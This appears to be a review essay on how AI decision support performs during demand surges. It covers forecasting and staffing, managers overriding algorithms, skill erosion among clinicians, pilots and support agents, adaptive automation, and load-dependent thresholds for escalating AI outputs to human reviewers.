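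In the researchers' regression, each missing nurse was associated with a two-minute longer wait. This is an average over all shifts, and the regression assumes that a missing nurse has the same effect at every load. Queueing theory predicts that most of the harm would fall on the busiest days. Nurses may also be hardest to find on those days, since a flu wave fills neighbouring hospitals and keeps some nurses at home. Hu and colleagues suggest paying more for short-notice shifts. *Artificial intelligence-driven forecasting and shift optimization for pediatric emergency department crowding* calls for forecasts that look further ahead without losing accuracy, which would give managers more time to find staff.

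A forecast can also predict new patients accurately but misjudge the workload because it leaves out returning patients. When waits are long, some people leave without seeing a doctor and return later, and others come back because their first visit did not solve the problem. *Dynamic Physician Rostering in Emergency Departments*, a modelling study, finds that rosters which ignore these returns put the wrong number of doctors on duty. If understaffing makes a Friday surge worse, more patients may therefore come on Saturday than a forecast based on last year's Saturdays would predict. The study suggests updating the forecast with return rates every day or week and adding short extra shifts in the riskiest hours.

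### When managers overrule the algorithm

Managers sometimes know about a surge before the software detects it. A nurse manager may have heard that a nearby hospital is turning ambulances away, or a shop manager may have heard that a festival is coming. Retailers have studied more carefully than hospitals have whether managers should overrule the algorithm in such cases.

The evidence is mixed. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. In a later car parts retail experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele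 (2025) found that profit was 4.92% higher when merchants could change the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm than when everything was left to the software.

One plausible explanation is that people are better at giving the algorithm information it lacks than at doing its calculation for it. A merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise, but turning that into an order also means weighing stock, delivery times and margins. Similarly, a nurse manager who expects 20 extra patients could add them to the forecast and let the software calculate the staffing. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

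Neither experiment compared peak seasons with normal ones, but the result for growing products may be relevant to some surges. Growing products have a short and misleading sales history. A first pandemic wave has the same problem, so a manager's judgment may well beat a model trained on earlier years. An ordinary January flu season is more like a mature product, because the model has been trained on many of them. Managers also have past flu seasons to draw on, but they probably remember the worst one best.

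Managers may override the timing of a decision as well as its size. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. A delay of a few days is harmless when shelves are full and suppliers are quick, but before a peak it can make stock arrive too late to meet demand.

The hospital in Hu and colleagues' pilot already collects the data it would need to judge its managers' overrides. Managers gave a reason each time they departed from the plan, and one of the most common was that they had called in more nurses because they expected more patients. The hospital could compare the number of patients who came on those shifts with both the forecast and the manager's expectation. If the managers were usually right, it should ask them how many patients they expect before the software makes the plan.

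## Do skills fade in normal periods, and does that show in a surge?

Managers can correct a bad forecast only if they can still judge demand themselves, and clinicians need to be able to work without their software when it fails. Regular use of AI could weaken both abilities.

### The operator who is out of practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when something unusual happens. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot, wait to see the effect and then adjust again. The extra adjustments add work and make it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from the operator's last change. Operators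 usually take over because something has gone wrong, so Bainbridge argued that they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

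Skill erosion can harm performance in a surge only if AI reduces staff's practice, their unaided ability falls as a result, and they then have to work without good AI advice during the surge. They may lack good advice because the AI has failed, they have switched it off, or the cases are unlike those it learned from.

Surges make gaps in AI support more likely. A hospital paused its sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave, when the new disease had also made them harder to interpret. Heavy use can also crash a system. At one customer-support operation, an engineer crashed the AI while testing how much load it could handle, and nearly all chats went without suggestions.

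Even a small loss of speed could matter in a surge. Suppose clinicians in the invented emergency department took 30 minutes per patient before they had AI, and would now take 31 without it. If the AI failed on an ordinary evening, that extra minute would lengthen the average wait by less than two minutes. On the surge evening, it would raise load from 0.95 to 0.98 and the long-run average wait from 1 hour 45 minutes to more than five hours.

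### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most direct evidence on whether AI lowers unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. After the introduction, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

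| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

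The study was observational, and the doctors may have been busier. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the freed time for patients on the waiting list. Doctors who hurried would have found fewer adenomas without losing skill. Data on how long the doctors spent looking would have helped to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

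However, these totals may exaggerate the rise in workload. They include diagnostic examinations but not the screening examinations that had previously filled the time. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the "before" group. The paper describes a complete count, but such similar numbers look more like a target of about 200 per centre.

A change in patients may be the bigger problem, because people from the waiting list could have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Detection on days with AI was also somewhat, but not significantly, below the earlier level, although randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

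The speed of the change is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons, but their experience also makes it less likely that AI eroded their skill so quickly. They may instead have become complacent, keeping their skill but searching less carefully. Patients would be at risk either way if the AI failed, but doctors could recover their attention much faster than a lost skill.

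Outside experts urged caution. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said other factors might have influenced the findings. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors using AI to detect growths might be shifting their effort to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

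### Newer colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

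| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed significantly between the periods before and after it had AI. The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI but did not clearly keep the improvement.

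The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out the Polish finding. The interval around the estimate for experienced doctors still includes a fall of about five points. AI also had no detectable effect on their performance while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

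The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear once people no longer have AI. That recovery would come too late to help if the software failed during a surge, because staff would have been using it only hours earlier. In this respect, the Polish study is closer to what a hospital would face.

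A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years at one centre. According to the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors could have improved over three years anyway, which might hide some loss of skill.

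### What airline pilots forget

Colonoscopy combines hand skills with visual search and judgment, and these may fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested manual and mental skills separately in 16 airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

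The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. All 16 had trained in navigating without the flight computer, but none still practised it, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older navigation equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

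The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments and introduced three faults. Pilots noticed that something was wrong in all but one of the 48 cases, but many did not work out what to do about it. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots triggered that warning at least four times.

Automation affected some pilots more than others. With the flight computer on, pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing. But pilots whose minds wander might navigate worse for other reasons.

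The study didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had less automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The copilot had also been told not to offer advice, which made the task harder than on a real flight. Still, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which people stopped flying for four months after training. They kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse.

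If hospital work is similar, a nurse would still be able to insert a drip after years of using AI triage, but might find it harder to keep track of 15 waiting patients and notice the one who doesn't fit the usual pattern. Triage software takes over part of this tracking and noticing, and a surge makes both more difficult.

### When automation stops

A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. For each measure it calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The correlation averaged +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it stopped and people had to do the task by hand.

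Both effects were stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Their averages were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second seems to come from only two experiments. Software that points out a patient's abnormal readings might therefore leave a nurse better prepared for an outage than software that assigns the triage category. The pattern did not seem to depend on how many other tasks people had, but there were too few studies to say much about heavy workloads.

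These experiments provide little evidence about whether skills fade. Most participants were students who were new to the task, so they had no long-established skills to lose. They probably did badly because they had not been following the task closely when the automation stopped. Bainbridge's operators avoided this problem by arriving early. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces.

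### Customer-support agents during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against skill erosion. It covers 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by chat for a large software company. After the company introduced AI that suggested replies, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

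The AI sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers see how agents managed without it. Chats during these outages were about 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents had AI. This suggests the agents had learned something from using it, since otherwise their chats should have been at least as long as before.

The improvement grew with experience of the AI. After only a month of use, agents were not much faster during an outage than they had been before AI, but after three months they were. Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month improved quickly, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement during outages even after long access. This is consistent with people learning by trying the AI's suggestions. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes the outage results as evidence that the system did not deskill the workforce.

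The outage results are uncertain because the estimates are noisy and outages did not happen at random. Chats also shortened more during outages than when the AI was working (10% to 15%), which suggests that the outage chats may have involved different kinds of problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether they solved the customer's problem.

The average may also hide a loss of skill among the best agents. They followed the AI more over time, even though it slightly lowered the quality of their work. The outage results are not broken down by skill, so they don't show whether these agents became worse at working alone. Such a loss would matter in a surge, when a company would probably want them to take the hardest cases.

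### When AI teaches and when it replaces practice

The support agents still did much of the work themselves. Even when the AI was running normally, it made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they received. When they tried a new way of explaining something, they could also see immediately how the customer reacted, and could use the same approach with the next customer.

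Doctors can learn less from a box around a polyp, because it shows where one growth is but not how to search the next stretch of bowel. This could explain why the less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI but didn't clearly keep the gain. The best doctors in Okumura and colleagues' study may have learned more because they already searched well and could work out why they had missed something.

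Whether people try a problem before they see the AI's answer probably matters too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from a language model's answers to maths problems if they first tried the problems themselves. Bainbridge similarly worried that if displays were so clear that operators didn't have to think about the information, they might not remember it.

AI is therefore more likely to teach users when they attempt the task, find out how it went and can apply the advice to the next case. If they only have to accept an answer, it is more likely to replace practice. In much triage work, nurses only have to accept the AI's answer, and they rarely learn whether the category was right. Working without AI would not give them that feedback either, but it would keep them in the habit of making the decision.

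### Has anyone measured this in a surge?

No published study appears to have measured whether people who had lost skill through using AI did worse during a surge. Even evidence from normal periods is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study directly measured clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. That study's result is harder to interpret because workload may have risen and there was no comparison group of equally busy doctors who had never used AI.

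Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data could support a better test. The company could compare AI outages when many customers were waiting with outages at quiet times, for agents with and without long experience of the AI. If skills had faded, performance during the busy outages would drop more among agents with long experience of the AI than among the others.

Testing this in medicine would require a large sample. To detect whether AI use lowers doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate by six percentage points more in busy periods than in quiet ones, researchers would need roughly 6,500 colonoscopies without AI, split equally between busy and quiet periods and between doctors with and without AI experience. The Polish study included 1,443 colonoscopies without AI.

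### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Working without the AI delays patients least in quiet periods, when taking slightly longer over each one barely lengthens the wait. Patients would still lose any protection the AI gave against mistakes, so a hospital might prefer simulated cases for dangerous conditions.

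Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate still fell. If that fall reflected a real loss of skill, regular AI-free days did not prevent it. However, the doctors did not find out on those days what they had missed. A hospital could give them that feedback by running the software silently and showing them its findings after they had finished looking, while they could still go back and check. In triage, nurses could choose a category before seeing the AI's during quiet shifts, when they have time to compare the two.

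Hospitals would also need to check whether the practice was working. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, since good results with AI could hide a decline in unaided skill. These measurements would be more reliable for departments than for individual doctors. A doctor who found adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided examinations could have a true rate from about 19% to 37%, so a fall of six points would be easy to miss.

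Drills can cover events that are too rare or dangerous to practise on real patients. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that teaching fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

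The pilot study gives a reason to take that advice seriously. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A hospital that holds the same announced outage drill every autumn could have the same problem. It would learn more by varying what fails and how many patients are waiting, and by sometimes having the software give wrong advice instead of shutting down.

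New staff may need this training most. Someone who has always worked with AI triage has no earlier skill to refresh, and the experienced colleagues who could take over will eventually retire. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may require the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

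## Does assistance that adapts to load work better?

If AI helps a hospital's staff in normal periods but hurts their performance in busy ones, the hospital can vary how it uses the AI. In the invented triage example, AI raised accuracy by four percentage points in normal periods and lowered it by three in busy ones. If the department switched the AI off during busy periods, staff would make 912 correct decisions per 1,000 patients instead of 906.

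That gain depends on recognising busy periods correctly. If the department also switched the AI off for 150 of the 800 patients who came in normal periods, it would lose all six extra correct decisions. If the AI helped even slightly at all times, leaving it on would be better than ever switching it off. Adapting assistance to load is therefore worthwhile only if the best amount or form of help changes with load and the system can detect when it does.

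### What sets off the change, and what changes

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists four basic triggers for adapting automation: critical events, the person's performance, body signals and a model of the person's workload. Designers can combine these triggers, and for a hospital or call centre, queue length is an obvious fifth.

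| Trigger | Possible use in an emergency department | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Minor alerts stop when 12 patients are waiting | The queue builds up after the surge has begun |
| Event | Settings change when a major incident is declared | Somebody has to foresee the event |
| Performance | Help appears after a nurse misses several test cases | The mistakes come first, and the system needs to know the right answers |
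| Body signals | Heart rate or sweating brings up help | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Workload model | Software adds up the demands of the tasks in hand | The software may not know about all the tasks |

Adaptive assistance can change the number of alerts, the level of detail, the form of the message or who carries out the task. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) argues that designers should relieve the mental resource that a task overloads. For example, a nurse who is already watching three screens gains little from a fourth, even if its contents are good. The air traffic tool that Willems and Heiney tested had this problem in heavy traffic.

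### Is it the timing or the amount?

People with adaptive assistance may do better because help comes at the right moment or because they get more of it. To find out which, researchers have to compare well-timed help with the same amount of help given at other times.

Parasuraman and colleagues' 2009 experiment showed a large apparent benefit from timing. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground robot on simulated five-minute missions. They identified targets, rerouted the robot, answered radio calls and watched for icons moving on a map. They had no aid on some missions, while on others software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements so far.

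| | Icon changes noticed in the second half | Reported workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Aid for everyone | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| Aid only for those doing badly | 57.8% | 23.8 |

However, the two aided conditions were almost identical in practice. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the aid came on, and participants got the same aid at the same moment as in the other condition. Excluding the participants whose aid stayed off did not change the statistical results. The timing and amount of aid therefore cannot explain most of the 15-point gap, which may be due to chance or to some other difference between the missions.

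The researchers had also expected adaptive aid to have a bigger advantage when the radio task was harder, but they found no significant difference. At the higher load, every participant's performance fell below the threshold that triggered the aid, so everyone got it. The same would probably happen on a very busy evening in a hospital if all the staff were struggling, and adaptive assistance would then work the same way as ordinary assistance.

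De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) ran a similar mission in which the aid depended on task load. According to the abstract listed under *adaptive aiding* on ScienceGate, participants reported lower workload, more trust and more self-confidence with adaptive aid than with constant aid or none. The abstract includes no claim that adaptive aid improved performance more than constant aid did. Lower perceived workload could matter over a long shift, but more trust and self-confidence without better performance might also lead people to check less.

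Other experiments give mixed results. In one simulated drone task, help triggered by body signals improved performance more than help given at random times, especially when researchers set the threshold separately for each person. In a driving experiment, however, automation that adapted to task demands increased workload and worsened performance. *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) tested software that pointed people to important information only if they did not already seem to be looking at it. The researchers expected this to produce the best performance, but the overall results did not confirm that.

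### Help timed by skin and mouse movements

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 32 people, recruited through a university, answered general-knowledge questions with five options each. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and software also tracked hesitation in mouse movements. When the software's estimate of mental overload passed a threshold, it offered help. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question for a language model to explain.

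After a first block of 20 questions without help, everyone completed three more blocks in random order. In the well-timed version, the software adjusted its threshold for offering help after every question. If someone got a question wrong without being offered help, the software offered it more readily. If someone refused help and got the answer right, the software offered it less readily. The mistimed version reversed these rules, and a third version changed the threshold at random.

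| | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Correct answers | Extra correct answers per accepted offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block, no help | – | – | 41% | – |
| Well-timed | 14.0 | 9.8 | 62% | 0.43 |
| Random | 11.2 | 6.8 | 55% | 0.41 |
| Mistimed | 11.5 | 6.0 | 51% | 0.33 |

Accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with well-timed help than with random help (95% interval 2 to 12) and 10 points higher than with mistimed help. But participants accepted about three more offers of help in the well-timed block than in the random one. The last column, calculated from the averages, divides the improvement over the first block by the number of accepted offers, and the result is almost the same for well-timed and random help. This suggests that good timing raised accuracy mainly by getting people to accept help more often, and did little to make each explanation more useful.

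Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that the acceptance rate differed significantly between the three versions but the number of offers did not. However, the experiment had no version that offered help on every question or kept a help button on the screen. The well-timed version made an offer on 70% of questions, so constant help might have worked just as well.

The number of offers also varied more in the comparison versions. With mistimed help, the mean was 11.5, the median was 16, and the spread was wide, so some participants must have received offers on most questions and others on very few. Reversed rules would tend to produce this pattern, because each missed chance to help makes the next offer less likely.

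Even the well-timed version would be hard to reproduce in a hospital. The software received immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which it used to adjust its threshold, and it had each question's difficulty in advance. Triage software usually has neither. Participants sat still with electrodes on one hand, whereas nurses walk, lift patients and wash their hands, all of which could disturb the readings. Even at a desk, the software's estimate of whether someone needed help matched the person's own answer only 61% of the time.

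Nobody was waiting for the participants to finish, either. They took an average of 17.7 minutes to answer 20 questions with well-timed help and 14.6 minutes with random help. The times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance, but a real slowdown of that size would overwhelm a department close to capacity. The experiment shows that people at a desk accept more help when software offers it at moments that suit them, but it provides little evidence that monitoring nurses' skin would make a crowded ward safer.

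### Handing a task back for ten minutes

Adaptive systems can also reduce the help they give. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used much the same flight task as the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated system monitoring the engines. Participants rarely noticed when the system failed in the first 40 minutes.

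Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting failures poorly had to do so. A control group's engine task stayed automated throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

Giving the task back to everyone on a fixed schedule worked, so a hospital might get the benefit without measuring anyone's workload. A short period of manual work shortly before a predicted peak could make staff more alert to the AI's errors as the peak begins. But the participants worked for only about 40 minutes after the automation resumed, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last through a shift.

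*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* also recommends less automation during quiet periods, on the grounds that people with too little to do lose track of the situation. Hospitals that follow this advice would give their staff some of the practice that protects against skill erosion. But they should keep any alert that catches dangerous mistakes, because patients need it just as much on a quiet night.

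### Who should make the change

Systems that adapt by themselves spare users a decision but can also surprise them. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared automatic changes with suggested ones, using 24 US Army aviators doing four cockpit tasks at once. When a pilot's estimated workload became too high, the system either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand it over. The display either explained the system's state and reasons or showed very little.

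Pilots understood the situation better and trusted the system more appropriately when they had to approve each handover. The explanations increased their workload and made them worse at monitoring, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The best combination was a sparse display with handovers that the pilot had to approve, and the worst was a detailed display with forced handovers.

The result on explanations is relevant to hospitals, which might naturally respond to a confusing change by adding a panel that explains it. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request or only in certain phases. All four conditions used adaptive automation, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would have done better with a fixed level of help. The researchers used a computer model of task demands because they considered it technically infeasible, for now, to decide reliably when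 to automate based on noisy body signals.

During a surge, each request for approval is one more interruption, and asking fails when the user is too overloaded to respond. One way to avoid this is to let people choose beforehand when the AI will step in. In Luo, Caetano and colleagues' *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with AI that could make the next few moves for them. Every second cost them one cent and every AI move five cents. In one mode, they pressed a button for help. In the other, they decided before each puzzle how long they could be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make.

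Performance was similar in both modes, but people viewed the AI more positively when they had set the timer. Hospital staff might also accept automatic changes more readily if they had chosen them before winter. For example, senior nurses could agree in October which alerts stop when 12 patients are waiting. Idle time would be a poor trigger in a hospital, because a nurse who has not touched the computer for ten minutes may be busy with a patient.

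### Sending fewer cases to people as the backlog grows

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) calculates how the rule for escalating cases should change with the queue. In its model, AI gives each case a risk score between 0 and 1, settles low-risk cases alone, and escalates the others to a team of human reviewers. This goes further than decision support, since people never see the cases the AI settles, but a hospital faces much the same choice when it decides which AI outputs a person should review.

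The best policy is to escalate a case if

expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of a review + cost of the delay that one more case causes.

In Wang and Rachev's model, the penalty for delay rises with the backlog, so a case needs a higher risk score to be escalated. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers raised their own threshold in the same way, but here the software raises it before anyone sees the case. If both happened at once, fewer risky cases would reach reviewers, who would also check them less. The model omits this combined effect because it assumes that human review is always perfect.

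The AI can also become unreliable, as the sepsis models may have done when COVID-19 arrived. Each error is then more likely, which lowers the score needed for escalation. In the paper's simulation, the expected cost of letting the AI settle a case is 50 times the square of its risk score when the AI is reliable, and 100 times the square when it isn't. A review costs 2. The threshold is therefore

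√((2 + delay cost) / 50)

when the AI is reliable, with 100 in place of 50 when it is not. The table applies this to three illustrative delay costs. It also gives the number of cases escalated each minute when ten arrive, using the simulation's mix of risk scores. The five reviewers can handle six a minute between them (the paper says 7.5, but its other figures imply six).

| Delay cost of one more case | Threshold, AI reliable | Cases escalated | Threshold, AI unreliable | Cases escalated |
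|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no backlog) | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| 16 (long backlog) | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 2.0 |

A surge can bring both a long backlog and an unreliable AI, which push the threshold in opposite directions. From the top left of the table to the bottom right, the threshold more than doubles and people see less than a third as many cases, even though the error cost doubles. A delay cost of only 2 cancels the effect of the doubled error cost and returns the threshold to 0.20.

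The policy can respond to unreliability only if somebody notices it. Wang and Rachev assume that the system always knows how reliable the AI is. In a real surge, queue length is visible immediately, while a rise in AI errors may take days to show up in patients' results. A system that adapted only to queue length would then reduce human review while AI errors were rising.

The proof that the threshold should fall when the AI becomes unreliable also requires the extra harm from errors to outweigh the extra congestion from more reviews, even for the safest cases. The simulation doesn't seem to meet this condition, because a case with a score of zero causes no harm whether or not the AI is reliable. The best policy in the simulation still lowered the threshold.

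### How much a changing threshold saves

In the simulation, a fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.4, compared with 27.0 for one that adapted to the queue and 26.1 for one that adapted to both the queue and the AI's reliability. This gap is weak evidence that adapting has a large benefit, because the fixed threshold was a poor one. It left the team of five reviewers with an average of 0.22 cases at a time, so they were idle more than 95% of the time while the AI made serious errors.

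The paper's stated parameters suggest that this threshold is not the best fixed one, although the paper describes it that way. With a fixed threshold of 0.3, people would review about 4.2 cases a minute, and the total penalty for errors, reviews and delay would be about 23 a minute. That is lower than the figure reported for the best adaptive policy, so the simulation can't show how much a hospital or company would gain by adapting. The direction of the rule doesn't depend on these figures.

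The comparison between the two adaptive policies is probably more informative. Taking the AI's reliability into account reduced total cost by less than 4% but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. A manager who looked only at total cost might decide that monitoring the AI's reliability was not worthwhile.

### When no rule is safe

Raising the threshold always shortens the queue, but an organisation may refuse to let AI settle cases above a certain risk. Wang and Rachev show that this limit leaves a minimum amount of work for humans. If that work exceeds staff capacity on average over the long run, any rule either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow without end.

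Suppose a hospital's staff can review 50 AI outputs an hour. Its safety limit requires them to review 40% of outputs when the AI is reliable and 70% when it is not.

| | Required reviews, AI reliable | Required reviews, AI unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Normal evening (100 outputs an hour) | 40 | 70 |
| Surge evening (120 outputs an hour) | 48 | 84 |

Staff can barely keep up with the surge if the AI stays reliable. If the AI also becomes less reliable, they fall behind by 34 reviews an hour, which leaves 136 waiting after four hours. No threshold can fix this without breaking the safety limit. The hospital would need more reviewers or fewer cases, and an emergency department has little control over how many cases arrive.

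A long-run average can hide a shortage of reviewers. If the AI were unreliable a fifth of the time, the hospital would need an average of 46 reviews an hour at normal volume, which is within its capacity. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, unreliable periods last five minutes on average, so reviewers can soon catch up, but a new virus can make a model unreliable for weeks. The hospital should therefore compare its staffing with the bottom right of the table as well as with the average.

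### Late changes and unstable ones

A trigger based on queue length can come too late. Suppose 14 patients an hour arrive for four hours at the invented department, which can treat ten an hour, and nobody is waiting at the start. Assistance that changes when 12 patients are waiting would change after three hours, with one hour of the surge left. A trigger based on arrivals could act within the first hour, but it would also react to some short bursts that would not have caused problems. Forecasts could give even earlier warning, as they do for staffing.

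Adaptive assistance can also repeatedly switch on and off. If extra help starts when 12 patients are waiting and it works, the number soon falls to 11, the help stops and the queue grows again. With 14 patients an hour arriving and ten being treated, the number waiting would change about 24 times an hour, so the settings could switch every few minutes. Separate thresholds would prevent most of this switching. For example, the help could start at 12 waiting patients and stop only when the number fell to five. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu studied ways of stabilising such systems and compared handing over a whole task with handing over part of it.

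People adjust to the help they expect, which makes an unexpected change harder to handle. One of Liu and colleagues' participants said of a block with fewer offers of help, "I kept waiting for it". Waiting wastes only a few seconds in a quiz, but a nurse who was used to sepsis alerts might take silence to mean that all was well, not knowing that the software had stopped sending them. Staff need to know which alerts are off, but given Vogl and colleagues' results, a single line on the screen would probably be better than a full explanation.

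The end of a surge is also risky. Kc and Terwiesch linked harm to days of overwork, so staff may be most tired just as the queue gets short. A trigger based on queue length would turn off the help at that point. Keeping it on until the next shift begins would be a simple precaution.

### Holding back alerts

Military researchers built an early version of alert throttling. In Aviation Today's *Q&A* (2005), a US Navy officer describes a prototype that held back low- and medium-priority messages, but not high-priority ones, while a soldier was doing something that needed attention. Software for ground vehicles could also switch between showing a message on the dashboard and reading it aloud.

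The same idea could save time in an emergency department. When AI wrongly flagged one patient in ten in the invented department, the false alarms added about 18 minutes to the average wait on the surge evening. Holding back half of these alarms would cut about ten of those minutes.

A soldier may be busy for only a few minutes, though, while a surge can last all night. If a hospital held back 12 minor alerts an hour for four hours, 48 would be waiting at the end, and at two minutes each they would take 96 minutes to clear. Some would no longer matter, because the patient had recovered or a doctor had already dealt with the problem, but the delay might have let other minor problems become serious. Each type of alert therefore needs its own rule on whether to delay or drop it, and a maximum delay.

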